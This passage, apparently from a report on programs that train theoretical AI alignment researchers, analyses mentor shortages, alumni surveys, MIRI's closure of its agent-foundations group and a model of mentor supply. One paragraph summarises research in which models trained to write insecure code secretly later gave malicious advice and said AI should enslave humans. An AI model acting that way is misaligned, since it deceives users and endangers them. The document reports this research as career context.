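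Errors spread in the same way. If each explanation loses a tenth of the important detail, someone six explanations away from the mentor gets only about 53% of it. That person can check a theorem against its written proof, but a misunderstanding about why alignment is difficult is much harder to notice. Peers are also poorly placed to judge a new idea, because perhaps none of them knows whether others have tried it.

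The seminar had many mentors for its 30 participants, so it was not a severe test of doing without them. AFFINE lists 19, including Demski, Kosoy and Richard Ngo, though three were organizers and some came only for part of the month. So many people applied that AFFINE added an online version on the same dates, which Bagiński and Roberts announced in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*. That version would have been a harder test, but AFFINE's retrospective doesn't describe how it went.

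### An argument about what to teach

AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) requested $179,520 to run the seminar, about $6,000 for each of the 30 people who eventually came. A private donor paid. The organizers originally planned to put participants into fixed groups of three to five from the second week. Linda Linsefors, who had helped run AI Safety Camp, thought this was a mistake. One of the organizers, known as plex, agreed that fixed groups suit joint projects better than learning, because people who keep mixing can teach what they know to someone new.

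Johannes Mayer had a more basic objection, that the organizers had no account of how to teach people to keep working on a problem when there is no obvious next step. In Mayer's experience, newcomers find this hard and escape into reading or linear algebra, which may be difficult but has a clear path. Mayer expected that studying existing work would not be enough to teach this skill.

Mateusz Bagiński, who created AFFINE, replied that people first need to know which approaches fail and why. The other skills would come afterward, in an 11-month fellowship for the ten or so most promising participants, though he expected most people not to acquire them. AFFINE never found the money for the fellowship, which was meant to answer Mayer's objection, so it has run only the seminar, which Mayer considered inadequate. Mayer still joined the seminar as a mentor.

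### Participants who expected to be judged

The organizers told participants that they expected no research results, but participants didn't believe them and kept trying to work out what they secretly wanted. One participant, commenting on *AFFINE a retrospective*, recalls a compulsory meeting halfway through at which the organizers told everyone to stop because they were concentrating far too much on producing something to show. The organizers report that they finally solved the problem by saying plainly that they wanted ambitious theoretical thinking about the whole of alignment.

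Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about seven years on alignment at MIRI, had warned them beforehand that the planned presentations could create pressure to "publish or perish". The participants may also have had good reason to be suspicious, because AFFINE had announced that it hoped to choose about ten of them for a funded year. It intended to favor those who helped others, but anyone who wanted a place still had a reason to impress the organizers.

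The organizers also think they scheduled too much. They now believe people learned most while standing around a whiteboard, and they want to leave more time for that. Next time they would explain the purpose from the start, begin with the hardest problems, and organize the fixed material better. It first seemed a flaw that a theory seminar included participants who wanted to work in policy or public communication, but the organizers have changed their minds. These participants said the seminar had been much more useful to them than events about governance.

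### What the survey can show

About a month after the seminar, participants gave it an average of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it. They rated its effect on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6, its long-term effect on their productivity at 8 and its effect on their mental state at 8.1. They were still in contact with an average of 7.3 people from the seminar.

The scores are good evidence that people enjoyed the month. The number of contacts may be more useful, because it measures something participants did, and newcomers outside universities depend on acquaintances for feedback. It doesn't show how many of those conversations were about research.

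The score of 8.6 is harder to interpret. It measures how much participants thought their views had changed, and a persuasive but mistaken teacher can change people's views a lot. People also judge their own learning badly. MIT's *Lec 1*, lecture notes on using AI to learn, points out that people's ratings of their learning follow how easy the material felt, even when that doesn't match how much they remember. It also mentions a 2025 study by the research group METR, in which experienced programmers using AI tools were 19% slower but believed they were 20% faster. Participants rated the long-term effect on their productivity after only a month, so those ratings were partly forecasts.

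AFFINE doesn't report how many people answered, and it had no comparison group. It could have asked participants to explain the alignment problem in writing before and after the seminar, then had mentors grade the explanations without knowing when each was written. This would have measured understanding separately from enthusiasm, though it wouldn't have shown whether anyone had become a better researcher. The organizers say they can't measure what they most wanted, which was for participants to think freely about the whole problem.

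A donor gave AFFINE $10,000 to prepare for its next event, and the organizers planned to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months. AFFINE says PIBBSS's organizers are interested in working with it. AFFINE does not seem to have published a call for applications to the January seminar by early December. It closed applications for the first seminar about five weeks before that seminar began, so a late January start was still possible.

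### Twelve hours of learning theory online

The cheapest program of this kind ran in March and April 2025. Gergely Szucs, then working with Kosoy, taught learning theory by video call for six weeks, and Kōshin of the Monastic Academy handled the logistics. Each week included a one-hour lecture, an hour of discussion and about two hours of problems. Szucs and Kōshin looked for people with the skills of a university mathematics student and selected them using two entry questions. Participants paid $200 and got back $25 for each week they attended and the remaining $50 for finishing. ARIA covered the refunds.

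The course covered questions such as how many examples a learner needs. Suppose a learner starts with 1,000 possible rules and discards every rule that fails on at least one of 200 random examples. A rule that is wrong 5% of the time passes all 200 with probability 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.000035. Even if all 1,000 rules were that bad, the chance that any survived would be at most about 3.5%. If a rule survives, the learner can therefore be fairly confident that the rule is right more than 95% of the time.

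This assumes that future cases come from the same source as the examples, which is often false for an agent whose actions change its surroundings. The organizers meant the six weeks as a trial for a longer course that would go on to cover such agents and infra-Bayesianism. Szucs and Kōshin reported a "very promising" number of applications, but Szucs left the field later that year, and the longer course doesn't seem to have followed. Kosoy posted a recorded course that is probably this one, so newcomers can still watch the lectures without taking up anyone else's time.

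### Mentor time and next steps compared

Szucs taught the whole group live for a total of 12 hours. Demski spends nearly as long alone with one MATS fellow over ten weeks. If one teacher were present for all 130 hours of the Intensive, a class of 16 would receive about eight teacher hours per participant, though most of that time is shared. AFFINE has published too little about its mentors' visits to allow a similar estimate.

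| Program | Experts' time | What it teaches | Next step for a good participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iliad Intensive | About 130 hours, shared by 16 people in April | A broad range of alignment theory, with exercises | Can lead to a three-month mentored Fellowship |
| AFFINE seminar | Talks and optional meetings with 19 mentors, some visiting briefly | How to think about the hardest problems, mainly through discussion | Contacts, but no funded fellowship yet |
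| Online course | 12 hours, shared by the whole group | The basics of learning theory, with weekly problems | No place reserved in another program |

The Intensive offers the clearest next step, since a mathematician who discovers a talent for the subject in April can be doing paid research with a mentor by June. People who finished Szucs's course that spring might have joined the mentorship program Kosoy had proposed for the summer, but Kosoy couldn't fund it. After AFFINE, participants had to find their own way into research. Benson-Tilsen had predicted that much of the month's value might be lost without a longer program afterward, since learning to work on alignment probably takes several years.

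## What alumni went on to do

If learning to work on alignment takes several years, the best evidence about a program is what its fellows are doing long after it ends. MATS has surveyed its alumni at least twice, PIBBSS has published its own count, and an independent analyst has looked up several hundred people from nine programs. None of these sources reports theorists separately, and most of the people they cover probably do experiments or policy work.

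### The 2024 survey of MATS alumni

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people (46%) answered. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control, and another 29% did alignment research independently. MATS reports the two groups together as 78%.

About 157 people had completed these programs, so about 85 didn't answer. Let x be the share of those 85 who were doing alignment work. The share of all alumni doing it is then

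0.46 × 0.78 + 0.54x ≈ 0.36 + 0.54x.

The true figure is 36% if none of the 85 were in the field, 63% if half were, and 90% if all were. The survey alone can't narrow this range. People who had left alignment had less reason to respond, which would make the share of the 85 in the field lower than 78%, although busy researchers ignore surveys too.

The 78% also combines people whom an employer chose to hire with independent researchers, who may have a grant or may be living on savings. For jobs and internships alone, the same calculation gives a range from 22% to 76%. The distinction matters more for theorists, because so few organizations employ them. One respondent described independent research as "incredibly grueling and lonesome", and another found short-term grants too stressful to continue with, so some of the 29% may not have stayed independent for long.

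Only a few of the answers MATS published mention theory. One respondent worked on "prosaic agent foundations" with MIRI's agent-foundations team. Another was in graduate school, applying game theory and decision theory to AI safety. A third was trying to break neural networks into parts because they believed interpretability has to succeed before research on agent foundations can properly begin. That person would be an experimenter by most counts, though the aim is partly theoretical.

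During or after the program, 68% of alumni had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. Only one of the 72 alumni in the statistics reported working on AI capabilities. Two more reported this but answered too late to be counted. Two of these three people were training models at Anthropic.

### The 2025 survey and its contradictions

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, a little over a quarter of the about 446 people it had trained by roughly the end of that year. It published results for 106 respondents on the website that analyzes its application data, and warned that the sample leans heavily towards engaged and successful alumni.

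The employment figures in the text and the tables don't match. The text says 50–80% or more of respondents worked at AI safety organizations, while the table gives 83–100% for every cohort, or about 101 of the 106 people. Another column puts 50–100% of each cohort at a "frontier lab", meaning a company that builds the most advanced models. That would be about 86 people, most of whom would also have to be at a safety organization. The frontier lab count includes all 18 people whose latest program was the extension after summer 2025, although that extension had barely begun when the survey went out. It is much more likely that the analysis miscoded the answers than that so many people had been hired.

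The explanation of why MATS helped has a similar problem. According to the text, respondents named connections and credentials more often than skills, but in the table, better research or technical skills come first with 32 mentions, ahead of a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The text is correct only if the last three categories are added together.

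Even without these errors, the survey would reveal little about any one cohort. MATS reported that after the winter of 2023–24, mentors thought 77% of the fellows they evaluated could write a first-author paper for a top conference. When surveyed about eighteen months later, seven of the ten respondents from that cohort and its extension had published at a top conference. But the cohort had 63 fellows, and what most of the others published is unknown, so the survey can't confirm the mentors' judgment.

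In its advertising for summer 2026, MATS said that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and that around 10% had co-founded startups in the field. The version MATS sent to a mailing list limits both figures to people who finished before 2025. By September 2026, MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* put the first figure at 75%, with no cut-off date. This figure may be lower because it includes people who had just finished and were still looking for work.

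### Counts from outside MATS and from PIBBSS

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* draws on more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS and 31 from PIBBSS, and finds that around 80% still work in AI safety. Because it uses profiles, the result doesn't depend on who answers a survey.

If the 80% figure also held for the first four MATS cohorts, x in the formula above would be about 82%, so people who didn't answer the 2024 survey would be doing alignment work about as often as those who answered. This makes a true figure near 36% look very unlikely. But the analyst calls the result "directional", used AI tools to extract some of the data, and used their own judgment rather than a formal definition to decide who worked in AI safety. The profiles also include current participants, who would raise the figure if they were counted as working in the field.

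About a fifth of the people in the dataset had done more than one of these fellowships or a similar one. If every program counts its own successes, some people will appear in several totals.

In its call for the Cape Town cohort, PIBBSS says it has more than 73 alumni and names some of their destinations, including Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute, Oxford, Harvard and Google. It gives no percentage, and a list of good destinations is compatible with almost any success rate. University researchers who took posts at Oxford or Harvard may also have been returning to the careers they already had.

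### Five theorists by name

The table lists a few individual theorists whose later work can be followed through public profiles and project pages. It starts with people who worked under John Wentworth or Abram Demski, or on agency at PIBBSS, followed by two who did theoretical work with other mentors at MATS.

| Fellow | Theoretical training | Next steps | Latest recorded work |
|---|---|---|---|
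| Thomas Larsen | MATS 2022 with Wentworth, then with Nate Soares | MIRI, then founded the Center for AI Policy | Something else: research at the AI Futures Project |
| Martín Soto | PIBBSS 2023, decision theory with Demski | Center on Long-Term Risk, then experiments with Owain Evans | Empirical safety and policy: the UK's AI Security Institute, 2025 |
| Mateusz Bagiński | PIBBSS 2024, on the concepts behind goal-directed thought | Created AFFINE | Theory, mainly teaching it |
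| Matthew Farr | MATS 2024 with Sahil K and Sophie Libkind | Continued the same research | Theory: conceptual research at Groundless.AI |
| Johannes Treutlein | MATS 2022 with Evan Hubinger, on honest predictions | Doctorate at Berkeley | Empirical safety: stress-testing alignment at Anthropic |

The details for Larsen and Farr come from MATS's *Thomas Larsen* and *Matthew Farr*. All five alumni still work on AI safety in some form, but only two clearly still do theory or teach it. Five people are far too few to give a rate, and they are unlikely to be typical, because people with successful careers are more likely to have public profiles and MATS presumably prefers to display alumni who speak well of it.

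About nine people in PIBBSS's 2023 and 2024 cohorts worked on agency or decision theory, but the table includes only two. Ammann and Nešić list what others did as fellows. Aysja Johnson argued that concepts which fit the natural structure of the world take less energy for an agent to use, so agents should tend to adopt them. George Deane and Giles Howdle studied whether systems that come to see themselves as having intentions could become better planners and seek power as a result. In 2024, according to PIBBSS, Magdalena Wache wrote a full mathematical account of how causes at one level of description relate to causes at another. Both accounts of the fellows' work were published soon after the fellowships ended, so neither shows where these people work now.

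Career information for Kosoy's MATS fellows is missing altogether. Posts such as *Infra-Bayesian haggling* describe the mathematics a fellow did during the program, but not the fellow's later career. The share of theory fellows who stay in theory is therefore unknown, though a search of CVs and professional profiles would probably fill most of these gaps.

An alumnus's employer does not reliably show whether they work on theoretical alignment. Naci Cankaya, a MATS alumnus, works at MIRI, where much of agent foundations began, but studies ways to verify how countries and companies develop AI, so that governments could enforce agreements to limit it.

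### Building a place to do theory

Alex Altair stayed in agent foundations and eventually created jobs in it. According to Dovetail, he dropped out of college twice and was a fellow at MIRI, a MATS scholar and a research lead at AI Safety Camp before leading the group. He would count as a success in a survey of who works in the field, but not in a count of results, since by his own account he had none after three years of research. Neither measure would include the work he has made possible for others, such as a Dovetail fellow's extension of DeepMind's theorem on world models. Because he went through three programs, it is hard to say how much any one of them contributed.

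Jesse Hoogland's path was quicker and led to a larger organization. He came from physics and joined MATS in the winter of 2022–23, in a stream on deceptive AI that Hubinger led, and stayed for the extension. There, according to MATS's *Jesse Hoogland*, he became interested in how AI systems develop during training. He helped organize two conferences on the subject, including one on singular learning theory. The conferences led to a new agenda called developmental interpretability, and he founded Timaeus to pursue it. By the following winter he was a MATS mentor, as MATS's *Winter 2024* records. In 2026 MATS listed him as leading a stream with Dan Murfet, a mathematician who had left the University of Melbourne to direct research at Timaeus. Hoogland developed a different agenda from his mentor's, an outcome that Adam Shimi hoped Refine would produce and thought apprenticeships discouraged.

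Other people can claim some of the credit. In its fundraising appeal, PIBBSS says that developmental interpretability began when Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of its board members, brought Murfet into AI safety. MATS also asked alumni in its 2024 survey how much the program had contributed to their achievements. The respondent who answered about Timaeus wrote that it was "very hard to say", and thought that a similar agenda would probably have appeared anyway but that "we" had brought it forward by more than a year.

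PIBBSS and MATS both count Simplex among their alumni's achievements. One of its founders, Adam Shai, has a doctorate from Caltech and spent more than ten years studying how brains produce intelligent behavior, most recently at Stanford. He did his work on patterns of belief inside trained networks as a PIBBSS affiliate. The same board member who recruited Murfet also brought in the other founder, Paul Riechers. MATS's *Paul Reichers*, which misspells his name, lists him as an alumnus who is "Founding Simplex". Both programs' claims can be true, but a donor who added together the organizations that each program says it helped create would count Simplex twice.

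Shai and Riechers were also experienced scientists before they arrived. They needed an AI problem their knowledge applied to and colleagues who could help with the engineering. A new mathematics graduate needs much more, so Simplex is weak evidence about what these programs can do for beginners.

### From decision theory to experiments

Martín Soto moved away from theory. *Martín Soto CV* lists degrees in mathematics and physics from Barcelona and a master's in logic. At MATS in 2022–23, he analyzed which mathematical safety guarantees could apply to language model training. The following summer, he worked with Demski on decision theory at PIBBSS. PIBBSS later quoted Demski as giving a 20% chance that Soto "will clearly surpass everyone else in AI alignment before we all die".

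In October 2023 Soto joined the Center on Long-Term Risk to model mathematically how many AI systems interact and to study how to prevent harmful conflicts between them. Ten months later he published a post called "The need for multi-agent experiments". He also joined a team, including Owain Evans, that ran experiments on current models. In one of the team's best-known papers, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user. When asked unrelated questions, the models then gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans. By April 2025 Soto was advising on safety protocols at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to SCAI's *Martin Soto* (2025), a profile on a Singapore government website.

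Given Demski's praise, Soto probably didn't leave decision theory for lack of talent. The title of his post suggests that he had come to see experiments as necessary, though better job prospects or the pleasure of faster results may also have mattered. His skill in logic may still have been useful, since someone who can find a hidden assumption in a proof can probably find one in a safety protocol. MATS and PIBBSS can both reasonably count him as a success, but his move is a loss for anyone who supports these programs to get more people working on Demski's questions.

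Treutlein made a similar move, from proofs about honest predictions to a doctorate and then, in 2024, to a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment. Two cases don't establish a trend, but most theorists have an incentive to move into empirical safety work, because companies and government institutes hire many people for it and agent foundations offers few permanent jobs.

### What fellows say they would have done otherwise

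A high share of alumni working in the field doesn't show that a program put them there. The most direct evidence of a program's effect comes from alumni. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. MATS reported the two answers together, so the figure doesn't show how many chose the weaker "possibly". Ten percent said the program had brought publication forward by more than six months, 14% said by one to six months, and 8% said it had made their work much better.

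The founders of organizations tend to make the strongest claims about these programs. Marius Hobbhahn says Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, almost certainly would not exist without MATS. His claim is plausible, because co-founders have to trust each other, and at MATS they could watch each other work for months before committing to anything. In the survey, 63% of respondents had met a research collaborator through the program, 82% rated their peers as a major source of value, and 72% said the same of their mentors. Theorists may benefit less from their peers, since those in the two agent-foundations streams of autumn 2026 had few peers who worked on the same problems.

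Two answers directly concern theory. Larsen says that without MATS he would have been studying Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism on his own. He liked the mathematics and had no view of his own about which parts of alignment were important. He believes MATS more than tripled how fast he learned. He ended up working in policy and forecasting. An anonymous alumnus would otherwise have spent more time learning to program, then probably some time on agent foundations.

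These accounts suggest that a program can increase the number of people in alignment and still reduce the number doing theory. Suppose ten people who would each have studied agent foundations alone go to MATS, and four of them switch to experiments. MATS would report that all ten were working in alignment, though only six would still be doing theory. Whether this is a bad result depends on how good the four would have been at theory. Larsen thinks he was studying agent foundations for poor reasons, and a program helps such people if it lets them notice this early.

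Some alumni were unsure that MATS had helped. One person would probably not have gone into technical research without it, and was less than 70% confident that the change was for the better. Another came away feeling that they didn't belong in the field. The experience slowed their interest and involvement, though they did not blame MATS alone.

PIBBSS has a better case than MATS for having changed people's careers, because many of its fellows come from fields where hardly anyone works on AI safety. Its organizers believed that the first fellowship had significantly changed what 12 of the 20 fellows would otherwise have done, mainly because many of the 12 had known little or nothing about AI risk beforehand. They also wrote that it was largely too early to judge whether people would stay in AI safety. The mathematician Yevgeny Liokumovich, who now teaches a graduate course on the mathematics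 of AI safety, is a clearer case. PIBBSS says he might not have moved into the subject otherwise. Still, everyone who applied already had at least some interest in AI.

### Why selection hides the effect

MATS chooses people who already have the skills and motivation to work on alignment, and many would have entered the field without it. In the 2024 survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, which indicates that they were already strongly motivated. If 70% of those admitted would have entered the field anyway, a rate of 78% among alumni means that the program made a difference for 8 in every 100. If only 40% would have entered, it made a difference for 38. The surveys can't distinguish these cases because they cover only people who were admitted.

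Kidd, writing when MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, thought such programs should be compared with a world in which junior researchers apply for grants, move to a city with a research community and hope that a mentor answers their emails. He added that many rejected applicants were very capable, and that some already had experience in AI safety but no better option than working alone. This supports having a program at all, but it also means that each fellow adds less to the total, because another strong applicant would otherwise have taken their place.

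The alternative that Kidd describes is probably worse for theorists. Someone working alone on interpretability can experiment on a small public model and see what works, but a newcomer to agent foundations has to find one of the few people who can judge a new definition. The same program could therefore make more difference to a theorist than to an experimenter, even if fewer theorists stay in their field afterwards.

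Applicants who narrowly missed a place are the best available comparison group for alumni. In summer 2026 MATS made 126 offers and put 63 people on its waiting list, and mentors had wanted all of them. Suppose that after two years 78% of the first group and 60% of the second worked in alignment. The gap would be 18 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it. The gap would be a slight overestimate of MATS's effect if mentors had ranked the better candidates higher. It might also be an underestimate, since some people on the waiting list would get a place after all and others would join a different fellowship.

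The same comparison would include too few theorists to be reliable. Only 36 of the people with offers and 39 of those on the waiting list had said they were interested in the Theory track. A gap of 18 percentage points between them would have a margin of error of about 20 points, so it could easily be chance. Combining three cohorts of that size would reduce the margin to about 12 points. MATS has application data going back to summer 2023, so it could now check which applicants from several past rounds, including those it turned down, still do theory.

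## How many senior theorists can supervise, and what limits them

Very few people now train fellows in theoretical alignment, and several of them do so for more than one program. Fellows who stay in theory matter partly because some of them will train the next group.

### Five programs with many of the same mentors

MATS, PIBBSS, AFFINE, Dovetail and CORAL have had at least 35 agent foundations mentors in total, counting people once for each program they mentored in. MATS had seven: John Wentworth, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Vanessa Kosoy in the early cohorts, and later Michael Cohen, Abram Demski and Richard Ngo. PIBBSS names Wentworth, Demski, Jan Kulveit and David Dalrymple (Davidad) among its past mentors, and Kosoy and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen have also supervised fellows there. AFFINE had 19 mentors, Alex Altair and Alfred Harwood lead Dovetail, and Kosoy leads CORAL.

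Five people account for 13 of the 35, so only 27 people remain once the repeats are gone.

| Mentor | MATS | PIBBSS | AFFINE | Own group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanessa Kosoy | Winters of 2022–23 and 2023–24 | 2025 and 2026 | 2026 | CORAL |
| Abram Demski | Summer and autumn 2026 | 2023 | 2026 | – |
| John Wentworth | 2022 and 2023 | Past mentor | – | – |
| Richard Ngo | Autumn 2026 | – | 2026 | – |
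| Jan Kulveit | – | Past mentor | 2026 | – |

The count of 27 is rough. It is too low because PIBBSS has had other mentors whom its call doesn't name, but some of AFFINE's mentors work mainly on other subjects, and three were its organizers. A few more people may also be available to supervise. When AFFINE first invited applications, it announced seven mentors who are missing from its final list, including Steve Byrnes, Cole Wyeth and Ramana Kumar.

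Mentors who work in several programs have to divide limited time among them. In 2026 Demski took part in AFFINE's spring seminar, and MATS listed him as leading a stream in both its summer and autumn programs, which together last at least 20 weeks. Kosoy also mentored at AFFINE and then at PIBBSS in the summer. A new program in agent foundations will therefore add fewer mentors than its list suggests, since it will mostly compete for the time of people who already teach elsewhere.

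### Who counts as senior

The 27 vary widely in experience. Mateusz Bagiński went from PIBBSS fellow under Benson-Tilsen to AFFINE mentor in two years, and Harwood took about as long to go from newcomer to co-leader of Dovetail. People like them can explain logical induction or find a gap in a proof, and a newcomer may learn more easily from someone who was recently confused by the same things.

An idea that nobody has worked on is harder to judge. If a fellow proposes an odd new definition of trust, the mentor has to guess whether it will lead anywhere, and it helps to have seen similar definitions fail. A reasonable definition of a senior theorist is therefore someone who has developed a line of research that others have taken up, and who can assess a new problem without asking a colleague. About ten of the 27 seem to qualify: the five in the table, plus Critch, Soares, Cohen, Benson-Tilsen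 and Davidad. Someone who knows the field well could defend a count of seven or fifteen.

Not all ten are available to supervise. Soares has turned to other work at MIRI, and Benson-Tilsen said he was out of date on the field's training programs. Only Demski, Kosoy and Ngo clearly offered to supervise agent-foundations projects of ten weeks or more in 2026. Kosoy planned to take two to four people in the program she proposed in 2025, and Altair couldn't keep up with four separate projects. At about four fellows each, the three could supervise a dozen people a year, or a few more if Demski takes four in every MATS cohort. Dovetail adds several places under less experienced leaders.

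### The end of MIRI's agent-foundations group

Theorists need a salary before they have time to supervise fellows. For about a decade, MIRI was probably the main employer of senior people in agent foundations. It turned to technical research in 2013 and began to lose confidence in that choice well before it closed its agent foundations group. According to its end-of-year update (MIRI, 2024), it first cut back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, then turned towards governance and public awareness in 2023.

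The group lasted until the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained in its June newsletter that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set it up, had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time, because AI was advancing so fast. MIRI considered giving the group a different focus, or letting it run itself under MIRI's charitable status with money donated for that purpose. It chose instead to part ways with the group, and Scott Garrabrant, Demski and their colleagues had to find their own support.

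MIRI praised the group's work, so its main reason for closing the group was time. An employee, writing under MIRI's fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2025) and giving a personal opinion, called the group "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The same employee was also willing to criticize MIRI's work, writing that another big research effort, in 2020 and 2021, had produced essentially nothing.

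Readers of the newsletter disagreed about the decision. One pointed out that MIRI was now campaigning for a halt to AI development, and that a halt is useful only if somebody uses the extra time to solve the problem. Another had drafted an open letter against the closure but, after talking to the team, came to think the researchers would be better off in an organization that believed in their work, where they could raise their own money and set their own agenda. An employee replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders had too little hope for agent foundations to keep paying for it.

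The immediate effect on the researchers was lost time. In August 2024, Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not secured any funding. MIRI's long decision process, followed by job hunting and grant applications, had taken up much of his research time that year. He set up a page where readers could pay him monthly, and one reader suggested adding a $10,000 monthly option, which would cover a researcher's salary.

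Demski now has a post at AFFINE, so the field did not lose him as a mentor after the closure. The closure may even have made him easier to learn from. MIRI had kept much of its research private, which Demski thought slowed the work by cutting researchers off from feedback. After leaving, he planned to publish more and open some of his research calls to the public.

Fellows lost MIRI's group as a possible employer, though. In a MATS survey from early to mid-2024, one former fellow was working with the group. Someone finishing a fellowship today would have to look to small organizations such as CORAL, or raise their own money like Demski.

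### How fast the number of mentors could grow

A simple model shows what it would take to replace the mentors who leave. Let N(t) be the number of senior mentors in year t. Suppose that each trains s fellows a year, that a fraction p of those fellows become mentors five years later, and that a fraction d of mentors leave each year. Then

N(t + 1) = (1 − d)N(t) + s × p × N(t − 4).

If the number of mentors has been steady at N, then spN people join each year and dN leave. The group grows only if

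sp > d.

Suppose there have been 10 mentors for the past five years, each training four fellows a year, and 10% of mentors leave each year. The group stays the same size if one in 40 fellows becomes a mentor.

| Fellows who become mentors | Mentors now | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| 2.5% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5% | 10 | 14.1 | 18.8 |

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured s, p or d for agent foundations. They show that a small difference in p has a large effect, and that growth is slow even when things go well. At 5%, the group eventually grows by about 6% a year and takes about 12 years to double.

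Four fellows per mentor is probably too high as an average. If three of the ten senior theorists take four fellows each and the other seven take none, the average is 1.2. One fellow in 12 must then become a senior mentor to keep the group at ten. If only 5% do, the group would shrink to about eight in five years. Getting the other seven to supervise again might therefore do more to maintain the group than a large improvement in the training.

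The record of past fellows is too short to estimate p. About 14 people in the first three PIBBSS cohorts worked on agency or decision theory, and at least one of them, Bagiński, has since become a mentor, though not yet a senior one. The chance of at least one mentor among 14 fellows would be 25% if p were 2% and 51% if p were 5%, so the record is consistent with either value.

The model also assumes that people leave at a steady rate, but a funder or employer can cause several to leave at once. Suppose three of the ten mentors left together. If p were 5%, the group would be back to ten within three years, because fellows trained earlier would still be joining it, but if p were 2%, it would never recover. MIRI's closure could have caused such a loss if its researchers had taken jobs outside the field.

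### Are there too few mentors?

AFFINE's organizers believe there are too few good mentors for apprenticeships to train many people, but the figures for MATS as a whole seem inconsistent with this. In winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor and offered far more places than MATS could fill. For summer 2026, MATS announced 100 mentors for only 120 fellows.

But few of those mentors could supervise agent foundations. A researcher who tests safeguards on language models may have time to supervise but be unable to tell whether a theorem about self-trust is interesting. MATS turned down nine of the 15 people who applied to mentor in the AI agency track that winter, so some potential mentors closer to theory went unused. But that track was much broader than agent foundations, and the advisors may have rated some of the nine too low to accept. The surplus shows only that MATS had enough mentors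 overall.

AFFINE's own seminar had 19 mentors for 30 participants, which also fits poorly with its organizers' view. The likely explanation is that a busy theorist will agree to give a talk or visit for a few days much more readily than to meet the same newcomer every week for three months. When applications to AFFINE surged, Bagiński and Roberts offered online participants discussions and some live sessions with mentors, but no mentored projects.

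Recordings and textbooks can replace some of a mentor's teaching. They are less helpful with what Kidd calls "illegible knowledge", the skills experienced researchers have but can't easily write down. For example, a mentor may sense that a definition is wrong long before they can explain why, and a fellow learns to do this mostly by watching the mentor. This part of the training depends directly on how many senior people are willing to provide it.

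Demand for these theorists is also growing. MATS now runs three cohorts a year. PIBBSS ran two in 2026 instead of one, and promised a dedicated mentor to each of the roughly 20 fellows in the second (PIBBSS, 2026). PIBBSS can find many of its mentors in other areas of AI safety, because its fellows work on many subjects. But every extra fellow who wants to study agency will need one of the same few theorists.

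### What more money would buy

The clearest case of money limiting supervision is the mentorship program that Kosoy cancelled in 2025 because she lacked the funding to accept even one person. She had already listed nine example topics. Her two to four places would have cost roughly $60,000 to $120,000, based on PIBBSS's estimate of $30,000 for each additional fellow. Interest was modest, so she might not have filled every place with someone qualified even if she had been funded.

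AFFINE had a similar experience on a larger scale with the 11-month fellowship it could not fund. Its organizers had estimated publicly that the seminar alone, at about $180,000, would provide 44% of the value of the complete plan, which cost $1.6 million. With $240,000, they could also run a minimal fellowship and reach 70%. They therefore expected the first $60,000 for a fellowship to add almost as much value as the next roughly $1.4 million.

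A commenter doubted these figures, and plex, one of the organizers, conceded that they were too optimistic for the cheap version. That version would have paid very small stipends to perhaps three to seven people living together in England, and many of the best applicants would have gone elsewhere. Even so, a fairly small grant would have let several promising people continue for most of a year.

Dovetail's first round is a weaker example. Altair was very impressed by the applicants and wished he had more funding to offer. But he didn't cite money as a reason for rejecting anyone, and he was already struggling to follow the fellows he had. The group grew when it had both a new grant and a second leader, Harwood.

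Funders can also free up existing mentors' time by paying their salaries. A year's salary for Demski in early 2024 would have saved him months of applications, and he could have spent some of that time on fellows. This is the quickest way to get more supervision, since a new senior theorist takes years to train. It can't add much, though, because there are only about ten senior theorists and some of them prefer other work.

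Kidd doubts that money alone is enough for AI safety as a whole. Organizations struggle to grow even when they have extra cash, and Kidd thinks the limit is the number of strong founders, field-builders and grantmakers. Grantmaking organizations find it very hard to hire. The shortage of grantmakers probably hurts theory more than experimental work. A grantmaker can look at an experimental group's results from last year, but may have to judge a theorist on an idea that has produced nothing yet. If few grantmakers can judge such ideas, a good theorist may go without funding even when plenty is available.

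### People who can find the question

Adam Shimi's experience with Refine suggests a shortage of people who can develop new research agendas. None of his participants produced a radically new one, although they had stipends and a mentor. They may have needed more time, but a lack of money or attention doesn't explain the result well. The researchers Kidd calls "Connectors" seem similarly scarce.

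Johannes Mayer, who criticized AFFINE's teaching plans, has seen newcomers avoid the difficult questions by choosing attractive, solvable problems that didn't matter much. Mayer knew of only one person, Wentworth, who had thought carefully about how to teach people to do better and had tried it with more than a few. Even Wentworth's MATS stream seemed to Mayer to cover only a fraction of the necessary skills. AFFINE now plans to study that stream and MIRI's old workshops before its next seminar.

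Ngo thinks programs may also be choosing the wrong people. AFFINE's organizers had said they wanted good team players who would care about saving the world if they thought it was in danger. Ngo replied that requiring team players could exclude some of the best scientists, and that the other requirement would favor people with a strong sense of mission, who in Ngo's view are often worse at open-ended theory. Ngo would rather look for clear thinkers and show them why the alignment problem is interesting. The organizers agreed that curiosity is valuable, but thought it essential to the program's atmosphere that participants would take the danger seriously. Nobody has compared the later work of people chosen in these two ways.

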